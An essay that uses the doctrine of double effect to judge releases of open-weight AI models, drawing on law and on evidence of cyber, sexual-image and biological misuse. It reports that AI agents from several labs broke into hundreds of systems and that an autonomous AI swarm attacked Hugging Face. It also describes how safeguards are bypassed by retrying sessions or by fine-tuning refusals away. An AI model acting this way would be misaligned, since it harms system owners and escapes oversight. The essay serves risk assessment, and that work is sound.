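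Some of the 35,000 variants may be harmless, such as one for putting an actor's face into a comic sketch. Those made for sexual images of people who haven't agreed to them fail, because any honest description of their typical output includes the abuse. Many of the variants are small additions to Stable Diffusion or Flux, general-purpose image models whose own release passes. The files may be almost the same, but the person who makes the addition performs a different kind of act from the original developer. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on misuse of language technology, draws the same boundary. It defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that people developed without harmful intent, which excludes tools whose primary use is harmful.

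### Where the law draws the line

Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The offence covers "information in electronic form", which presumably includes weights. It applies if a reasonable person would consider that the supplier is providing the item for making such images. As in Murphy's sledgehammer example, the test does not depend on what the supplier privately hoped for.

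The offence is broader than the first condition of double effect. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the ban covers these generators even when people use them for consensual images, though a supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A tool for consenting adults would pass the first condition because it has an innocent description.

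Another part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, not yet in force in August, covers things "made or adapted" to create images of child sexual abuse. But ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess such generators for purposes like testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Giving a model to an authorised tester is a different kind of act from giving it to everyone, so a description of a release has to include who receives the weights.

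Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones complaining that the bill did not cover general-purpose models, which people can manipulate into producing the same abuse images. An amendment set out in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required providers to assess that risk. The first condition of double effect also does not cover general-purpose models that people can misuse in this way.

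The Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament amended the EU's AI Act to ban systems intended to make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if the provider lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The rule for systems intended to make this material matches the first condition of double effect. The rule for other systems depends on foresight and precautions, which a developer using double effect would have to consider separately.

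### Irreversibility

Nobody can recall published weights, but that doesn't make publishing them wrong in itself. If it did, every open release would be wrong, including the release of a small translation model that no one could seriously misuse. Publishing a scientific paper would be wrong too, since readers can't unlearn what it taught them.

A narrower ban is more plausible. Murphy allows that some kinds of act may be impossible to specify without mentioning their typical consequences, so someone might forbid "irrevocably giving the public the means of mass killing", whatever the benefits. A laboratory could adopt that as a fixed limit and cite it when someone argued that the benefits were enormous. But it could apply the limit only after finding out what its model made possible. The act also sounds wrong far more because of "mass killing" than because of "irrevocably".

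Irreversibility makes more sense as something that worsens the effects, since it prolongs any misuse. Cataldo's list of circumstances includes how and when a person acts, and he assigns circumstances to the third and fourth conditions. On this view, large enough benefits could outweigh the permanence of a release, though the developer would also have a reason to wait or to offer the model through its own service first. A reviewer should not count irreversibility against a release under both the first condition and proportionality.

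### Unlawful data and broken duties

The coding laboratory may have trained its model on data it had no right to use. Cataldo also counts "by what aids" someone acts among the circumstances of an act. If the data is a circumstance, it belongs under his later conditions, so his account doesn't show that the release fails the first. A strict reader might still conclude that the tainted data rules out the release, since Cataldo holds that a single defect makes an act bad.

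Collecting the data and publishing the model are separate acts. A US federal judge drew a similar distinction in June 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, ruling that training on the books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A laboratory can owe compensation for how it got its data even if releasing the model later is not wrong in itself.

The release becomes wrong in itself if it passes on material the laboratory had no right to share. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them. If users could extract private medical records from the coding model, publishing it would also publish the records, however useful the model was to programmers. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. A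 model trained on such images may hold no recoverable copies, so publishing it is not necessarily the same as distributing them. Its developer would still have a strong reason to retrain it without the images.

Whether a broken legal duty matters at this step depends on the duty. EU law requires a public summary of the data used to train a general-purpose model. A laboratory that releases a model without one breaks the law and should publish the summary, but the omission doesn't make the release an immoral kind of act. The ban on intimate-image generators is different, because making sexual images of people without their consent would be wrong even if it were legal.

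A promise not to publish the weights would be harder to set aside. If the laboratory had made one to a data supplier, the release would break that promise as well as give programmers the weights. Some moralists would rule it out for that reason. Murphy suggests how there might be exceptions. He regards lying as wrong, yet he thinks a person may lie to the Gestapo to protect Jews in hiding. He justifies this as the lesser evil, without relying on double effect, but only when there is no third choice. The laboratory could keep the weights private or ask the supplier to waive the promise.

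## Does the developer intend only the good, and does the good come about without the misuse?

The second condition, intention, forbids the coding laboratory to intend the break-ins. The third, concurrence, forbids it to use them as a means to the good it hopes for. The two overlap, because anyone who chooses a harm as a means also intends it. A reviewer would still check them separately, reading the developer's plan to judge intention and tracing how each benefit would come about to judge concurrence. Almost every release passes on intention. Concurrence is harder to satisfy, mostly where somebody is counting on the misuse to bring in money or teach the public a lesson.

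### The test of intention

In Uniacke's version of the usual test, agents ask themselves whether they would still achieve their aim if, against expectation, the harm did not happen. The driver whose brakes have failed can answer yes, since missing the pedestrian would not stop the driver from achieving that aim.

The laboratory can also ask whether it would be disappointed if there were no break-ins. If there were none because nobody had downloaded the model, it would be disappointed, but for a different reason. It should instead imagine the programmers and security teams working as planned while every intruder gives up or runs into a well-defended target. The laboratory would then have everything it wanted, so it doesn't intend the break-ins, however sure it is that some will happen.

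Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model could honestly say that it intends only the good and doesn't need the misuse to achieve it. Real exceptions are harder to find than hypothetical ones. For example, a firm that sells protection against hackers might publish a hacking model to frighten companies into buying its product, or an intelligence agency might publish one in the hope that criminals would attack a rival country's banks. Both plans would fail if nobody misused the model, so both developers intend the misuse.

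Almost every developer passes this test, so a reviewer learns little from a pass. A laboratory passes whether it spent a year on safeguards or an afternoon, and whether it expects ten break-ins or ten thousand. The test detects developers who make use of the victims, but it doesn't detect carelessness. A release committee should treat a failure as very serious and a pass as the minimum.

### What developers say they want

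On 3 December 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a summary of its AI risk policy, in which it repeats its commitment to open weights and gives its reasons. Cheng (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek expects open weights to speed up academic research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. DeepSeek also mentions local control of data, and defences that organisations can customise to depend less on closed systems that might fail.

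All these reasons pass Uniacke's test, and so does the one that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives as the most persuasive, that open weights are the only way for an AI to be truly the user's property. People have the freedom that comes with owning their copy outright whether or not anyone abuses it.

Developers also have commercial reasons, which they tend to emphasise less. *When guardrails go wrong*, from AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, says that open models make cyber defence easier, and also calls open sourcing "a well established business strategy". Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) argues for releasing more American models partly because it would be very risky for American laboratories to abandon the open-weight market. A company can also profit from giving models away if it sells something people need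 to run them. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon, which rents out computing, both signed an open letter supporting open weights that Astral Codex Ten describes.

Governments and their supporters also see open models as a source of national influence. When an American company used a Chinese model to investigate a cyberattack in July 2026, the state-run Global Times quoted experts who said this showed the value of China's vision of open, shared AI (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*).

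None of these aims breaks the second condition, which forbids intending the bad effect. A developer can seek customers or admirers without intending a break-in. Mangan's wording also requires the agent to intend the good effect. A company that cares only about profit, and not about the programmers who benefit from a release, can still meet this requirement, because it can normally win them over only by giving them something useful. It therefore intends the usefulness as a means to profit, much as a baker who cares only about money still intends the bread to be edible.

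Commercial motives are a reason to distrust a company's judgement, but they don't mean that it wants its models to cause harm. Liu (2026), reporting on DeepSeek's risk management policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says it remains to be seen whether companies will carry out safety commitments they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, an essay on models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, goes further and calls publishing such a model "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have outsiders check the company's estimates of harm.

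### How a company can have an intention

A driver can answer Uniacke's question by thinking about what they want, but a company can't, and the people in it may want different things. Suppose the laboratory's head of research wants outside scientists to study the model, its sales director wants to take customers from a rival, and a board member wants the country's models used abroad. All three vote to publish. No reason has a majority behind it, so counting what people privately wanted couldn't reveal the company's intention.

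The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company has an internal decision structure, which consists of its lines of authority and its rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. When people decide something through that structure and in line with the company's policy, the decision counts as the company's, and the company has its own reasons for it. On this account, an engineer who privately hopes someone will use the model to break into a badly defended bank's systems does not make the company intend a break-in. But if the board approved a strategy that relied on break-ins, the company would intend them even if most of the staff had never heard of the strategy.

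DeepSeek's policy describes a structure of this kind. According to Liu, a committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights for the company's more capable models. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Cheng adds that the document DeepSeek publishes with each model must include the reasons for releasing it. Someone applying French's account would begin with those reasons.

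Reviewers should look beyond the stated reason, because a company can write down a noble reason and act on another. One objection to French's account is that managers could avoid having a corporate intention by keeping the real plan out of the minutes. Budgets and targets are harder to disguise. A reviewer could take the laboratory's forecast of downloads and income, remove everyone likely to misuse the model, and see whether the case for publishing still holds. This applies Uniacke's question to the forecast. It also gives the reviewer evidence to use besides disapproval, which tends to make people call a harm intentional.

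### Deliberately not looking for misuse

Suppose the laboratory's managers suspect that the model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, and they cancel the tests that would show whether it is. They have behaved badly, but cancelling the tests doesn't mean they intend the break-ins, since they would be glad if their suspicion turned out to be wrong.

Aquinas called this kind of ignorance "affected", meaning that people choose not to know, either to have an excuse for doing wrong or so that knowledge won't hold them back. He thought such ignorance makes the wrongdoing no less voluntary and perhaps more so. That still doesn't make the harm intended. The traditional doctrine has a category for harm that an agent permits without aiming at it, which the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* calls "indirectly voluntary".

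American law treats wilful blindness in a similar way. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, courts treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In double effect, knowing about a harm corresponds to foreseeing it, so the managers who cancelled the tests would have to justify the break-ins as foreseen effects.

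*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* holds that some very dangerous releases would probably do more good than harm overall, but that it is unacceptable for a company not to test its models properly for those dangers. This supports treating inadequate testing as a separate fault, one a developer can commit even with an innocent purpose and a permissible means of achieving the good.

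Refusing to look can sometimes be evidence of a worse intention. Suppose the laboratory also sells access to the model through its own service, and staff notice that much of the income seems to come from fraudsters. If managers tell staff to stop studying the customers so that the laboratory won't have to close the accounts, the managers are protecting income they believe depends on fraud, and the fraud has become part of the business plan. Publishing weights also prevents a developer from seeing what users do, but that is wilful blindness only if the developer published partly to avoid finding out.

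### Two routes from one release

To check the third condition, a reviewer traces how the release leads to each effect. A programmer downloads the model and uses it to write payroll software, which lets a small company pay its staff on time. An intruder downloads the same model, uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's network and steals the patients' records. Both effects depend on choices made by someone other than the developer, and neither brings about the other, since the payroll software would work just as well if nobody had stolen the records.

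The good therefore follows from the release as directly as the bad does, which satisfies even Connell's stricter wording. The same is true of most releases. The condition is met even if the intruder acts on the first day and the programmer takes a year, because Connell's wording concerns causes, not timing.

People on both sides of the open-weights debate sometimes judge misuse and benefits by different standards. A supporter may say that misuse is too remote to count because it depends on other people's decisions, but so do most of the benefits. An opponent who holds the laboratory responsible for every foreseeable intrusion should also give it credit for foreseeable benefits, such as payroll software.

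Mangan's formula refers to a single good effect, but a release usually has many. The most sensible extension is to examine each benefit separately. If the misuse is the means to a benefit, the reviewer excludes that benefit and asks whether the others would justify the release. The release fails if they wouldn't, or if the developer is publishing for the sake of an excluded benefit.

### Revenue and popularity that come from misuse

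Developers usually give weights away for free, but misuse can still bring them money or attention. In the simplest case, investors are impressed that a model has been downloaded a million times, and some of those downloads came from people who use it to break into computer systems. Investors would have been nearly as impressed without those downloads, so the benefit doesn't depend on the misuse and the release passes this check.

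Suppose the licence requires any business built on the model to pay the developer a share of its income, and one of those businesses sells ready-made scams. The developer receives that business's share only because people use the model for fraud. The bad effect produces the good one, so the developer may not count the money in favour of the release. If its plan to recover the cost of training relied on such payments, the release would fail both conditions. Likewise, the developer can't count new customers who heard of the model only because someone used it to shut down a hospital.

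In a less obvious case, the developer needs the wrongdoers as users but doesn't need their wrongdoing. Suppose an investor will fund the laboratory if the model reaches a million downloads in its first month. The laboratory forecasts 970,000 from ordinary users and 50,000 from people who want to break into computers. Without the intruders, it would miss the target. Yet if the police arrested every intruder after the downloads but before any break-in, the laboratory would still get its money, because the funding depends only on the number of downloads.

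In a 2000 paper on what she calls the doctrine of triple effect, the philosopher Frances Kamm describes a host who wants to give a party but dreads cleaning up alone. The host expects the guests to feel indebted and help, and goes ahead for that reason. But the host doesn't give the party in order to make them feel indebted, so people can rely on an effect without aiming at it.

The laboratory with the download target also relies on the intruders without aiming at their crimes, so it barely passes. Its position would be much worse if it tried to attract them, such as by advertising the model's hacking skills on a criminal forum. Even without doing that, it resembles Grisez's gun-shop owner, who keeps a known killer as a customer for the profit. A reviewer should discount funding that the laboratory could get only by supplying people it expected to do harm.

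### Defenders and attackers with the same model

The strongest recent example of a benefit from open weights comes from a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, describes a swarm that carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but this required submitting large amounts of real attack data, and the models' guardrails blocked the work. The company complained that those models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The team then completed the analysis with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2.

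The developer didn't use the attack as a means to this benefit, even though Hugging Face would have had nothing to analyse without it. A smoke alarm is also useless without fires, but its maker doesn't use fires as a means to anything. The alarm is good because it limits the damage when a fire breaks out, and people would lose nothing they cared about if there were never another fire.

The attacking system belonged to OpenAI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), so the attack didn't depend on Z.ai's release of GLM 5.2. Hugging Face would have got the same help from the model even if nobody had ever misused it.

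Saxe points out that defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix bugs before a program goes on sale, or before anyone exploits them. This benefit doesn't depend on a crime, so it passes the test too.

Harms and benefits are harder to count when defenders and intruders use the same model. Suppose intruders attempt a hundred break-ins that would have been impossible without the laboratory's release, and security teams use the model to stop sixty of them. The laboratory can say that its release led to forty break-ins rather than a hundred. It can't also count stopping the other sixty as a benefit, because nobody would have attempted them without the release. Stopping an attack counts as a benefit only if the attack would have happened anyway, as it would have at Hugging Face.

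The argument from defence can also support giving defenders a model first instead of publishing it. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as "a defender's window", a limited time to give defenders advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same abilities at once. Publishing this way doesn't violate concurrence, but a laboratory that cites the window as its reason for publishing should explain why it isn't giving security teams the model first.

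### Making society resilient by exposing it to attacks

Attacks sometimes lead to improvements. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tightened controls on its computer clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses "Black October", a month in which researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in popular software. He expects an expensive "forced industry update" to a new way of working with software. A developer could go further than Lambert and argue that publishing a capable hacking model benefits society, because the attacks that follow will make everyone strengthen their defences.

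Much of this strengthening requires no victims. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Firefox's programmers can repair such a flaw before anyone loses a file. If the laboratory hopes its model will help people find such flaws, the benefit comes from the research and the release passes.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a society can learn before anything goes wrong. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, which means identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Governments can forecast what a planned model will be able to do, developers can test it before release, and a limited release lets them watch how people use it. Reports of actual incidents are only one more source of information. The American research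 agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

An Astral Codex Ten essay takes a more pessimistic view of how people learn. It argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. It predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then step in long before society collapses. It therefore argues that campaigners worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that give no early warning. The essay admits that accepting the damage from crime sounds callous.

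The essay doesn't recommend publishing models so that the attacks will happen, even though the benefit it describes seems to come about through harm. It addresses campaigners, who don't publish models, and it expresses some hope that defenders will prevent even a small disaster, which nobody whose plan needed the disaster would hope for. A developer who used the same argument would be predicting that public reaction will limit the damage. The prediction may be wrong, but it concerns the size of the bad effect, so it doesn't violate concurrence.

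The argument does fail when the developer publishes in order to teach the lesson. Suppose the laboratory's director says that hospitals will never repair their networks until a few of them lose their patients' records, and wants to release the model to bring this about. If no intruders attacked, the hospitals would learn nothing and the plan would fail. The director is using those patients as the terror bomber uses civilians, whose deaths are meant to change other people's behaviour.

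Philosophers disagree about how to treat a harm so close to the chosen means, but one prominent version of the doctrine rejects the excuse that the director's plan requires only alarm and that the patients' losses are incidental. Warren Quinn, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, objects to deliberately involving people in something to their harm so that their involvement serves the agent's purpose, even if the harm itself isn't useful. His objection applies here because the director needs intruders to get into real patients' records.

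A better reply is that people often cause harm as a means without doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life and a dentist who probes to find where it hurts. A company may also pay testers to break into its own network. But in each case, whoever suffers the harm also benefits and has normally agreed to it. The patients harmed by the misuse did not agree to it, and most of the improvement would happen at other hospitals.

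If Astral Codex Ten is right that people learn only from disasters, that doesn't help the director either, because the plan then can't work without victims. If hospitals can learn in other ways, the laboratory could show them the flaws without harming patients.

The essay on biological weapons mixes these arguments. It predicts that open weights will reduce the danger of AI systems escaping human control, partly by helping outside researchers and partly by making society more aware of what AI can do. It also predicts many deaths and treats them as a harm, calling them "a large tax in blood". The research would be just as valuable if nobody died, so that benefit passes the test. Greater awareness passes to the extent that people learn from seeing the model at work. Anything they would learn only from the deaths can't be counted as a benefit. A laboratory that held the looser, secular version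 of the doctrine could try to count it, but it would need a much stronger justification and would have to admit that it was using the people who died.

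## What misuse can a developer foresee, and how surely?

The coding laboratory doesn't intend the break-ins, but it has to justify those it can foresee. It can foresee misuse with roughly three degrees of confidence. Misuse is practically certain when a model has so many users that somebody will almost inevitably misuse it. It is probable when the evidence favours it but a reasonable person could still disagree. In the third case, catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered epidemic, is possible, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating its probability.

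A developer can underestimate or overestimate how surely it can foresee a misuse. It might dismiss ordinary crime as speculation because it can't name who will commit it, or treat a catastrophe as certain because someone has written a convincing account of how it could happen.

### Many users, none of them known

Suppose a million people download the coding model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it to break into a computer. The laboratory should expect about ten intruders, even though it would almost always be right to assume that any particular user is innocent. If the users decide independently, the chance of having no intruders is about one in 22,000. In general, if each of n people independently misuses a model with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows.

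The chance of misuse therefore depends on the size of the audience. With the same p but only 10,000 downloads, the chance of at least one intruder falls to about 10%. The developer of a specialised tool for a few thousand biologists can't assume misuse is certain just because it is certain for popular chatbots.

The calculation also assumes that the model can help with the misuse. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If it can't, it will fail every user, so the chance that someone makes a virus with its help is at most 10%, however many people download it. A large number of downloads can therefore make break-ins nearly certain while an epidemic remains only possible.

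The laboratory can also be sure that some misuse will happen without knowing how bad it will be. Ten intruders might deface ten websites or shut down ten hospitals. Still, the laboratory can't call the first break-in bad luck, because it expected some misuse.

### Break-ins

In a forecast of the cyber threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that most hacking groups below the top rank were "almost certain" to use or adapt commercial and open-source AI models. It also judged that releasing capable open-source models "likely lowers the barrier" to building similar models and specialised hacking tools. On the fixed scale British intelligence assessors use, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, and "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%.

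Attackers have since done much of what the NCSC forecast. On 24 November 2026 its officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an intrusion. Security testers originally built these for authorised work. The officials said attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost by combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's own servers. So open weights contributed to the rise, but the officials didn't say by how much.

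The security company CrowdStrike has more specific evidence about open weights. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Johnson reports that even an easily available model such as China's DeepSeek can become a powerful hacking tool when used with a sophisticated framework. Loui said that the safeguards on these older models were easy to overcome, and that attackers who were refused could often just start a new session and try again. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told a model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the AI agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

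The evidence from the United States is mostly about AI in general. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The technical details in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) identify a framework called ARTEX, but not the models that attackers ran with it. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and a presidential order requires the term, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. She adds that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

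Counts of AI-driven intrusions can also include some that nobody ordered. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in 2026. Those cases are a poor basis for predicting what criminals will do with published weights.

This evidence makes it practically certain that intruders will use a capable open-weight coding model, but it is less clear that the model would create many new intruders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks' advantage over human attackers was that they worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failures and cost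 little to run. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) similarly describes hackers becoming more comfortable adding AI to what they already do, and underground markets selling altered models and AI-powered hacking services.

All of that concerns people who were already breaking into computers. The Argentine case suggests that a beginner could now do the same, since the instructions required so little skill, but one case isn't enough to tell how many beginners will try. The laboratory should treat new intruders as probable and their number as unknown.

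### Sexual images

For image and video models, the evidence that people will misuse open weights is even stronger. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It placed about two-thirds of them in the most severe legal category. The count covers only videos its analysts found, so the increase partly depends on where they looked and what people reported, but a change in search methods could hardly explain such a steep rise.

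The total covers AI-generated videos from any model. Other work by the foundation links the problem to open weights. In 2023 its analysts examined 11,108 AI-generated images from a single dark-web forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. They found that offenders could download everything they needed and then make unlimited images offline, where nobody could detect it. In 2025 they reported that people appeared to be making videos by further training freely available models on real abuse material.

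For adults, the best evidence on open weights is the count by Hawkins and colleagues of model variants for making images of identifiable people. They found millions of downloads, which measure demand but not how many abusive images people made or how many victims there were.

Closed services can cause the same harm on a large scale. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. After a public outcry, the company behind Grok restricted the feature, which it could do because the model ran on its own machines.

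A developer that publishes a capable image model today can therefore be practically certain that somebody will use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and nearly as certain that somebody will use it to make sexual images of children. This misuse is less of a concern for the coding laboratory because its model doesn't produce images. Someone could still use the model to write software for a website that "undresses" people in photographs, but the website would need another developer's image model.

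### Biological and chemical weapons

No terrorist attack that used an open-weight model to cause mass deaths is on record, so a developer has no past rate to consult. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to do.

The research organisation Active Site published the most realistic experiment, a laboratory trial, in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group.

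That result doesn't show that AI is harmless. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a worrying effect, although it could rule out an enormous one.

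Another team, including researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices at a computer instead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The AI-assisted novices also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

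The two results are compatible because AI can supply an answer that a novice couldn't have found, but the novice must still handle the cells, notice the contamination and repeat failed steps. A developer that relied on the computer test alone would probably overestimate what amateurs could do in practice. Neither experiment was designed to measure what open weights add, and both used models that are now old. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so people can now download models well ahead of what Active Site's novices had.

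Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that written instructions tend to leave out. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. These results are good evidence that open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones on biological knowledge, but they don't show what a person could make with gpt-oss-120b.

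There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including some known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and making and handling such a substance is a separate obstacle. The model was also specialised for chemistry, so a developer of language models can learn little about its own risk from the experiment.

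*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from an imagined attack and works back to the mistakes that led to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that a "major" attack is one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. He thinks it isn't too difficult to predict that the likely routes are biology, chemistry and computer systems. He also predicts that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

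These predictions describe how a first attack would happen, and a developer can't use them to work out the probability that one will. The prediction about models also covers almost every model except closed ones with good safeguards. It gives open-weight developers a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't indicate whether an attack is near or a century away.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This forecast covers what extremists will typically do, so it doesn't exclude a rare disaster. A laboratory releasing a general language model should regard its use for extremist propaganda as at least probable.

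Mass-casualty weapons belong in the third grade, and more data might not move them out of it soon. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that estimates of catastrophic harm suffer from "deep ambiguity" because analysts haven't observed or even anticipated many of the possible events. Nobody can assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of. They propose that some people write detailed catastrophe scenarios and others estimate the likelihood and damage of each, much as an insurer's underwriters would. The estimates would still be partly guesswork, but other people could inspect them.

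The laboratory knows something about its model and can find out more before publishing it, so Hähnel's advice to stay out of research when nobody knows what a technology could do doesn't quite fit here.

### What tests before release can reveal

Zhang describes three main ways to test a model for dangerous abilities. Developers can run automated assessments, ask experts to try to get harmful help from the model, or run trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Any of these can show that a model is dangerous. If the coding model breaks into a well-defended test network, the laboratory knows it can do so.

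When testers fail to break through a model's safeguards, the result proves much less than a success would, because they may have asked badly or given up too soon. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

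The result also depends on which attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they begin, by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Active Site tested novices over eight weeks, so its results are weak evidence about how much a model would help a trained virologist with a private laboratory and two years. A trial could refute a specific claim about a beginner working alone for two months, but "the model doesn't help terrorists" is too vague to check.

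Even an accurate test measures a model only with the tools available at the time. An independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, found it competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Lawfare. Anyone can later connect such a model to a better framework, which plans the attack, tracks what has worked and prompts the model to try again. CrowdStrike's attackers were getting useful results from older models this way. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) compared a sample of techniques for improving finished models, including better tools and further training. Most of them raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in the original training compute would have, and some as much as a more than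 twentyfold increase.

People are practically certain to use fine-tuning, or further training, to remove refusals from any popular release. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed, and notes that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile training. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge that the developer left out. How much it adds is much harder to predict, because it depends on what data people can get and how well they use it. A developer can learn something about the likely effect by deliberately altering its own model before release.

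A test result is best read as a minimum estimate of what users can do with a model, because better tools can let them do more after release. Better tools can also improve a closed model, but its developer can retest it with each new tool and restrict it if necessary.

Testing a model cannot reveal who will download it or what they will want. The history of similar releases is a better guide, though it has gaps. The NCSC says the current frameworks are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network, but according to Martin, it warns that future ones may be stealthier. Victims may also never find out which model an intruder used.

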